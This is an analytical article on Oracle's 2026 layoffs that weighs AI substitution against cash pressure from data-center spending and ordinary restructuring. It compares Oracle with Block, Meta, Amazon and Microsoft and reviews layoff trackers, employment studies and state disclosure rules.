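In September 2026, Millward read dozens of LinkedIn posts by people Oracle had just laid off. These people had worked in OCI, Cerner and NetSuite (Oracle's software for smaller companies), and included a customer success executive with 26 years' service. One manager had worked on keeping AI chips in OCI's own facilities available to strategic partners, which does not seem to be a declining part of the business. People choose whether to announce a layoff on LinkedIn, so the posts can show which units lost staff but not which lost the most.

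Two of the people on Millward's list lost their jobs despite having used AI extensively. A support engineer with about 12 years at Oracle wrote of analyzing logs with ChatGPT, Claude and other systems, and a security analyst had worked with OpenAI's Codex. AI may have made their teams productive enough to need fewer people, but it is equally possible that Oracle cut the teams for some other reason.

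IANS's *Oracle begins fresh layoff round as AI infrastructure spending soars* (2026) gives estimates of 7,000 to 10,000 cuts in that round, which Oracle has not confirmed. Some teams reportedly shrank by 10% or more. If those reductions came from percentage targets, they would suggest cost-cutting, because AI would not make the same share of every team unnecessary. Under such targets, OCI could lose people even while Oracle was spending heavily on its buildings and chips.

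### How much was ordinary restructuring?

Oracle has made deep cuts for reasons unrelated to modern AI. In September 2017 it dismissed about 2,500 people by unofficial counts, many of them working on Solaris, an operating system it had acquired with Sun Microsystems. Bryan Cantrill, a former Sun executive, estimated that the core Solaris engineering team lost about 90% of its people, Fortune (2017) reported. Oracle was abandoning most of the product, so it concentrated the cuts there. The 2026 headcounts show no cuts as concentrated as these.

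Constellation Research raised a broader version of the same explanation, that Oracle was returning to a normal size after buying Cerner. Oracle had about 143,000 employees in May 2022, just before it completed the purchase, according to its annual report for that year. In May 2026 it was back to about that size, with 141,000.

The match is striking but proves little about who left. Oracle sold much more cloud computing in 2026 than in 2022, and it could have reached the same total with a very different mix of staff. A delayed merger cleanup also does not explain the timing of the largest cuts. Oracle still had 162,000 employees almost three years after the purchase, and the largest cuts came after its previous restructuring plan, which it explicitly linked to acquisitions, was "substantially complete" by May 2025.

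That previous plan, which Oracle adopted in fiscal 2024, is a better baseline for judging what was unusual about fiscal 2026. Oracle's accounts show which businesses paid the severance under both plans.

| | 2024 plan, two years | Share | 2026 plan, to May 2026 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud and software | $304 million | 41% | $659 million | 37% |
| Hardware | $26 million | 3% | $78 million | 4% |
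| Services | $82 million | 11% | $307 million | 17% |
| Other, mainly development and administration | $334 million | 45% | $760 million | 42% |
| **Total** | **$746 million** | | **$1,804 million** | |

The newer plan cost 2.4 times as much in half the time, but Oracle divided the money similarly. If coding tools had been the main reason for the increase, the share in the last row, "other", should have grown, since Oracle does not assign its developers to the three businesses above it. Instead, that share fell slightly. However, the figures measure severance rather than headcount, and "other" combines programmers with finance and legal staff, so a modest shift toward cutting developers might not show up.

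Services is the exception, with a share about 50% larger than before. That is consistent with the fall in the business's costs, but it doesn't show whether AI was the cause.

The old plan, a rough guide to how much restructuring Oracle does in an ordinary year, cost an average of $373 million a year, about 21% of what the new plan cost in fiscal 2026. If severance per person was similar, restructuring on the old scale would explain only about a fifth of the layoffs. The share unrelated to AI or the data centers could be larger, because a company can have an unusually big reorganization without AI, or smaller, because some of the earlier cuts may already have involved AI or the data centers.

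### Contractors, cheaper countries and new hires

Oracle could also have cut jobs by moving work outside the company. Its services business spent more on outside contractors, but not enough to replace most of the people who left. Independent firms that install Oracle's software might also have taken on some projects. Rhos Dyke, the founder of one such firm, told Millward that the September layoffs could bring more work to Oracle's partners. He also thought AI might be replacing some of Oracle's engineers. His remarks are not evidence that Oracle had already moved work to partners, because he was describing an expectation and stands to gain from the extra work.

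Washington requires employers to state whether a layoff results from moving work elsewhere or contracting it out, according to the Washington Employment Security Department's *When Washington's version of the WARN Act applies*. CTV News reported that Oracle described the Seattle cuts as part of a "reduction in force and other terminations". Oracle also ruled out both relocation and outsourcing, according to *Oracle latest tech giant to announce Washington layoffs*, a machine-written summary from AllMind AI. If the original notice confirms this, it is evidence that Oracle did not send the Seattle jobs elsewhere, though the notice covers only 491 jobs.

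Oracle hires in cheaper countries "to manage expenses", according to its annual report. But the cuts don't look like a large-scale move of US jobs abroad, which should have kept the foreign workforce steady while the US workforce shrank. The foreign workforce fell by 12,000, and the US share of all staff fell only from 35.8% to 34.8%. Oracle may have moved some jobs from expensive foreign countries to cheaper ones, which these figures can't show.

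The only figure in circulation for job cuts in India is unreliable. Invezz's *Oracle shares sink after annual filing reveals 13% workforce cuts* cites unnamed reports that more than 12,000 of about 30,000 employees there lost their jobs. That would equal or exceed the entire net fall outside the US, leaving no net reduction in the other countries combined. The figure is too high unless Oracle hired many replacements or thousands of those laid off were still serving notice in May. If it were correct, it would be strong evidence against a general move of work to India.

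Oracle's $1.8 billion severance bill suggests that it hired many people while laying others off. Divided by the net loss of 21,000 jobs, the bill comes to about $86,000 per job. Under the terms reported in September, an employee with average tenure would get twelve weeks' pay, so $86,000 would imply a salary of more than $370,000. Pay during notice periods and more generous packages abroad probably explain part of this high figure. The rest would make sense if Oracle laid off considerably more than 21,000 people and hired new people for some jobs.

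Oracle's recruitment figures also suggest a skills mismatch. It filled only 20% of its open posts above entry level internally in fiscal 2026, down from 29% the year before. With thousands of its employees losing their jobs, it could have moved more of them into vacancies if their skills had matched. Oracle was still recruiting for AI and data center work in September, even though Ford had reported a hiring freeze in its cloud unit in March.

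## How Oracle compares with other AI layoffs of 2026

Oracle was shorter of cash than the other large technology companies whose layoffs reporters linked to AI. In fiscal 2026 it spent $1.74 on capital expenditure for every dollar of cash its operations brought in. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were also building data centers on a huge scale, but in the years below their operations brought in enough cash to pay for them. Block, a payments company, had almost no such construction to pay for.

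| Company | Year | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Spent per dollar of cash | Free cash flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | To May 2026 | $32.0 billion | $55.7 billion | $1.74 | −$23.7 billion |
| Amazon | 2025 | $139.5 billion | $128.3 billion | $0.92 | $11.2 billion |
| Meta | 2025 | $115.8 billion | $72.2 billion | $0.62 | $43.6 billion |
| Microsoft | To June 2025 | $136.2 billion | $64.6 billion | $0.47 | $71.6 billion |
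| Block | 2025 | $2.6 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.06 | $2.4 billion |

The gap between Oracle and the others narrowed in 2026. In February, Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion in capital expenditure for the year, and in April Meta raised its forecast to between $125 billion and $145 billion. Each plan exceeds the company's 2025 operating cash flow.

### Block's bet on its own tools

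Block made a much stronger claim about AI than Oracle did. On 26 February 2026 it announced that it would cut its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* attributes the whole reduction to "intelligence tools", and in it Jack Dorsey predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year. Oracle listed AI among several reasons and did not say how many of its cuts were due to AI.

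Block had no data center bill to pay. It held $8.4 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2025, and in the fourth quarter it bought back $790 million of its shares, five times what it spent on property and equipment all year. Renting AI would count as an operating expense instead, but Block's product development expenses fell 8% that quarter because it spent less on software and cloud services. This makes it hard to agree with Conger, the analyst who counted Block among the companies whose job cuts pay for AI. If Block needed cash, it was for its loans to customers, which used $3.0 billion over the year.

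Block's layoffs are best described as an anticipatory cut. The letter contrasts acting at once with "acting tentatively over the coming months and years", so Block was cutting ahead of what its tools could do. Some substitution is also likely, since Block had already built an AI tool called Goose to run more efficiently, according to Mason in *Jack Dorsey’s Block slashes nearly half its staff in AI bet*. *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the finance chief attributed the decision to advances in AI over that period.

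Block would probably have cut some of these jobs anyway. Less than three weeks before the letter, *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) described a much smaller cut with a more ordinary purpose, efficiency. Block had been restructuring since 2024, while its share price lagged. It had 13,000 employees in late 2023, then cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. Baller Alert is an entertainment site that relies on Business Insider for much of this account, so its details need some caution.

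If the efficiency push was part of the February total, up to about 1,000 of the 4,000 job cuts were ordinary restructuring. That would leave about 3,000 to attribute to AI.

Block's results since then are good but don't settle the matter. In August, Dorsey said that Block was developing and shipping products faster with nearly half its staff gone (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). Adjusted operating income rose 92% to $923 million in the third quarter, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the growth almost entirely to lending through Cash App, Block's consumer payments service. A lender can grow quickly for a while with fewer employees, just as Oracle can collect on support contracts it has already signed.

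Block never retracted its explanation. It rehired about four people within weeks, and one of them said the company's leadership had blamed a "clerical error", according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). People Matters, a human resources publication, called the numbers marginal.

In November, Block cut jobs again, although Dorsey had argued in February that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. The internal notice named customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content. It mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but not AI, Baller Alert reports. The notice comes closer than the February letter to describing tools replacing workers, because it names departments and a kind of work.

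Block's figures can also be used to check the estimates of Oracle's savings. Block expects its February cuts to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or roughly $200,000 to $225,000 per job. At those rates, 21,000 job cuts would save Oracle $4.2 billion to $4.7 billion a year. Oracle's actual savings are probably lower because more of its staff work in cheaper countries.

### Meta, Amazon and Microsoft

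Meta linked its job cuts to its spending, which Oracle never did. In April 2026, Meta told employees that it would cut about 10% of its workforce, or about 8,000 people, starting on 20 May, and leave about 6,000 open jobs unfilled. Janelle Gale, its head of human resources, wrote that the cuts would make the company more efficient and help "offset the other investments we're making". Meta's largest investments were in AI and the data centers to run it, so the cuts are best explained as a way to help pay for AI.

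Yet even at a generous $400,000 per job, cutting 8,000 jobs would save Meta $3.2 billion a year, less than 3% of the capital expenditure it forecast for 2026. On the low estimate, Oracle's saving is about 5% of its fiscal 2026 capital expenditure. If Meta's managers cut jobs to offset investments even though the saving would cover so little of them, Oracle's similarly small saving is not good evidence that its managers had some other motive.

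AI tools may also have made Meta more willing to cut jobs. In January, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that projects which once needed big teams were now being "accomplished by a single very talented person". Meta may therefore have cut some of the 8,000 jobs because of both AI tools and costs.

Amazon gave several explanations for its layoffs. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees to expect AI to shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. When Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs that October, its head of human resources, Beth Galetti, described AI as the most transformative technology since the internet and wrote that Amazon needed fewer layers of management. Two days later, Jassy told analysts that the cuts were "not really financially driven, and it's not even really AI-driven", at least for the moment. He attributed them to culture, by which he meant that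 Amazon had added too many people and layers. Amazon cut another 16,000 jobs in January 2026, and Galetti again cited layers and bureaucracy.

By Jassy's account, ordinary restructuring best explains Amazon's layoffs. He had reasons to play down both AI and a shortage of money, since employees dislike hearing that software will replace them and shareholders dislike hearing that money is short. Amazon's free cash flow had fallen from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025. Still, his denial is more believable because he withdrew the AI explanation, which was fashionable and which investors might have welcomed.

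Microsoft cut about 15,000 jobs in two main rounds in May and July 2025. In a memo that July, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that the company was thriving, its capital expenditure was higher than ever, and its overall headcount was "relatively unchanged". Microsoft had 228,000 employees in June 2025, the same as a year earlier, though that count preceded the July round. Oracle's workforce, by contrast, shrank by 13%. Ordinary restructuring best fits Microsoft's cuts, because a company that replaces as many people as it lays off is changing its mix of staff.

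Microsoft's later cuts are harder to classify. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (Bussewitz, 2026), an Associated Press article from October, names Microsoft among the latest companies to announce AI-related job cuts. The list includes both jobs that companies considered redundant and jobs they cut to free money for AI, so Microsoft's inclusion is consistent with substitution, an anticipatory cut or a funding cut.

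### How trackers count an AI layoff

Most reports on the scale of AI layoffs rely on Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts the job cuts that US-based employers announce and sorts them by the reason given. Employers announced 692,510 cuts from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. They attributed 142,393 of these cuts, or 21%, to AI, according to Challenger figures cited in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. That number was 160% higher than a year earlier.

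The monthly figures swing too much to measure what AI can do. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. The 97% drop from May to October does not reflect an equal drop in AI's capabilities. A few large announcements dominate each month's total, and the companies making them change. In November those companies were "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies", Andy Challenger said, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

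Some of those announcements describe cuts that may take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. A tracker that records such a plan in the month it is announced counts people who may keep their jobs for years.

Challenger's AI category may also include layoffs in which AI didn't replace the workers. Andy Challenger argued in April that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, it is replacing "the money for those roles" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). On that view, cutting salaries to buy chips counts as an AI layoff just as much as replacing workers with software.

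Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. The count includes only announced layoffs, so it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink through resignations. Faisal (2026) objects in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* that the bank has not shown how it counts these layoffs.

Comparing Goldman's count with Challenger's suggests that the totals depend partly on judgment. Challenger's total since it began tracking AI in 2023 is 214,218, or about 193,000 without November 2026. Goldman's count for nearly the same period is about 15,000 higher. Classifying a single company of Oracle's size differently would be enough to produce that gap.

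Layoffs.fyi, a website that the entrepreneur Roger Lee started in 2020, uses company statements and press reports to list layoffs at technology companies, whatever the reason. Journalists sometimes cite its totals in articles about AI, but the totals include workers whose jobs were made redundant by a merger as well as those replaced by a chatbot.

Oracle is difficult for all of these counts because it gave several reasons for its cuts and never announced a number.

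| Count | What it needs | How Oracle could enter | How Oracle could escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Challenger, all cuts | An announced or reported number | Through state layoff notices or press estimates | The cuts outside the notices have no official number |
| Challenger, AI cuts | A number and AI as the stated reason | Through its March claim about smaller teams, or its annual report | Under restructuring or another reason |
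| Goldman Sachs | An announced layoff with AI named as the reason | If one reason among several is enough | If AI has to be the main reason |
| Layoffs.fyi | A layoff at a technology company | Whatever the reason | Its size, if nobody supplies a credible number |

How much Oracle adds to a count of AI layoffs depends as much on which job figure the tracker uses as on which reason it records. The 1,794 jobs in Oracle's spring notices from four states equal about 1% of Challenger's AI total for January to November 2026. The net fall of 21,000 equals 15% of that total, although some of those cuts happened in 2025 and more than half were outside the US. The unconfirmed figure of 30,000 would equal 21%. A tracker could defend any of several entries for Oracle, including zero, but none would measure how many jobs AI took over.

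### Is AI an excuse or a secret?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said at a summit in India in February 2026 that some companies were "AI washing", or "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do." He said AI was also actually displacing some workers, but he did not know the proportions. Altman had a reason to play down AI's role, because public anger about lost jobs is bad for OpenAI, but he also had a commercial reason to exaggerate what its products could do.

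The research firm Oxford Economics had made a similar case a month earlier. It argued that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should be growing unusually fast, and it was not. It suspected that some companies were presenting ordinary layoffs as good news. The productivity argument works against claims of mass replacement across the economy but is much weaker against a claim about one company, because even ten times Oracle's 21,000 job cuts would be too few to show up in national figures.

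Companies have reasons to blame AI for layoffs. A chief executive who over-hired in 2021 can present the cuts as foresight, and a company with slowing sales can look modern instead of weak. Investors may also reward the explanation. Block's share price jumped after it announced its layoffs. That announcement was at the center of a dispute that Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) describes as real fear of displacement on one side and deep cynicism on the other.

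Robinhood, the trading app, cut 10% of its staff in June 2026 without mentioning AI. Its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said the aim was to keep the organization lean (Pizzolato, 2026, *Robinhood to cut 10% of staff, doesn't mention AI as a factor*). Block was reportedly planning efficiency cuts of about the same size before it gave AI as the explanation.

Employers also have reasons to hide that AI has replaced workers. Employees who learn that software replaced their colleagues may leave or stop helping to improve the software. Unions, customers and politicians may object. An employer that calls the same cut a restructuring avoids most of these arguments. Block's wording may be an example. It made AI central to its explanation to investors in February, but mentioned only "better tools" when it wrote in November to the people losing their jobs.

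Executives have little to gain from exaggerating or hiding AI's effects in an anonymous survey. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. More than 80% of the firms reported that AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the firms expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three. These results are evidence against widespread, unreported replacement of workers by AI, at least up to early 2026. They are weaker evidence about large technology companies, which are a small part of any such sample and use AI far more than most firms.

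Executives surveyed by Davenport and Srinivasan often reported cutting jobs in anticipation of AI, so many companies that blame AI may be mistaken rather than dishonest. The research firm Forrester reports that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI. It expects half of those layoffs to be quietly reversed, with the new jobs offshore or at lower wages (Stan, 2026, *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*). The regret suggests that these employers expected AI to work, since an employer that used it only as an excuse would have no reason to regret its failure.

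Two well-known companies have admitted this kind of mistake and reversed course, though nobody knows how common such reversals are. Klarna, the Swedish payments company, began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025, and its chief executive acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on a chatbot to cut costs. Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI quality-control tools fell short, Bussewitz reports.

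Oracle publicized its small programming teams in March, which does not fit a company simply hiding AI's role in its layoffs. But its conduct does not fit simply using AI as an excuse either, because it did not publicize the teams in its June results, when investors were worrying about its spending and the excuse would have been most useful.

### What the employment studies find

Economists have tried to avoid relying on employers' explanations by comparing jobs that AI can do with jobs it can't. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, used monthly records for millions of US workers from the payroll company ADP. It ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of their work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed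 after late 2022. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations.

The economists controlled for company-wide changes, which matters for a case like Oracle's. If a company cuts every department by a tenth to save money, jobs exposed to AI shrink at the same rate as other jobs, and the comparison shows no effect of AI. Oracle's published figures allow only a crude version of this test. Research and development's share of the workforce barely changed, which is what a broad savings drive would produce. But Oracle does not publish its employees' ages, so it could have lost young programmers without the loss showing in these figures.

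The Stanford result is based on exposure, which measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether an employer used it. Young programmers also faced other problems after 2022, including higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The economists still found the pattern when they left out technology companies and computer jobs, which makes those explanations less likely but does not rule them out. The effect has since grown. In August 2026, Stanford's Digital Economy Lab put employment among the most exposed young workers about 19% below where it would otherwise have been, according to Faisal.

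Harvard researchers Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger compared companies instead of occupations in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), using résumé and job-posting data for about 285,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept growing.

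Most of that decline came from slower hiring rather than more departures. If AI usually reduces jobs this way, layoff announcements are poor evidence of its effect, and a mass layoff like Oracle's needs another explanation, such as a shortage of cash or a change of strategy. The main weakness of this evidence is that firms that advertise for AI specialists may differ from other firms in ways that also affect junior hiring.

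In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution measured how quickly the mix of occupations across the US labor market had changed since ChatGPT's release. They found no discernible disruption from AI, because the mix was changing only slightly faster than in the early years of personal computers and the internet, and the change had begun before ChatGPT. This is compatible with the Stanford result, because workers aged 22 to 25 in a few occupations are too small a group to shift the national mix much. The employees of any one company are also too small a group to do so.

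The newest figures still show AI affecting a narrow set of jobs, though a wider one than in 2025. Goldman found drags on employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, Lichtenberg reports. Industries that had adopted more AI had higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, weaker payroll growth. The bank called the relationship statistically significant, but the correlation can't show which came first. In June, Goldman estimated AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries.

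In August, Goldman still described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October it saw them spreading to finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. Wilkins is skeptical that automation explains the layoffs. He cites a report by the workplace analytics company ActivTrak that found people who used AI worked 90 minutes a day longer than those who did not. The people who used AI may have worked longer hours anyway, but remaining staff can cover for lost colleagues by working more.

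Goldman expects larger effects from AI later. Its economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The bank therefore thinks the wave of AI layoffs that didn't arrive in 2026 is delayed (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

Oracle does not follow that historical pattern, since it cut jobs while its revenue was growing by 17%. Its data center program may have put it under the kind of financial pressure that other companies feel only in a recession. If so, a shortage of cash would explain the timing of the cuts, even for jobs that AI had made unnecessary.

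### What employers have to disclose

In March 2025, New York became the first US state to ask employers whether "technological innovation or automation" is a reason for their mass layoffs. The question is on the form employers file to give advance notice of the cuts, and those that answer yes have to name the technology, such as AI or robots. Nearly a year later, Bloomberg reported that none of the companies that had filed notices, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had answered yes.

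Amazon's answer is at least consistent with Jassy's statement that its October cuts were not AI-driven. No employer answered yes, which could mean that AI rarely replaces whole groups of workers at once, or that employers with several reasons to choose from prefer a less controversial one. The answers can't distinguish between these explanations because employers don't have to say how much AI contributed or provide evidence.

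Oracle's spring notice in New York covered 62 jobs, so the company also had to answer the question. If it answered yes, that would be its only known statement tying AI to a specific group of layoffs. Oracle could also have answered no without contradicting its annual report, since the reductions it attributed to AI could have happened elsewhere.

Connecticut's similar requirement has applied only since October 2026, too recently to show how employers will respond. The bill that Senators Hawley and Warner introduced in November 2025 would require companies to report both layoffs and jobs left unfilled because of AI, which would capture the slower hiring that the Harvard researchers found. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

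Of these measures, only the June 2026 House draft would require a company in Oracle's position to estimate what percentage of a mass layoff was due to AI. An estimate limited to US layoffs would still leave out most of Oracle's reductions, because 12,000 of the net 21,000 jobs cut were outside the US.
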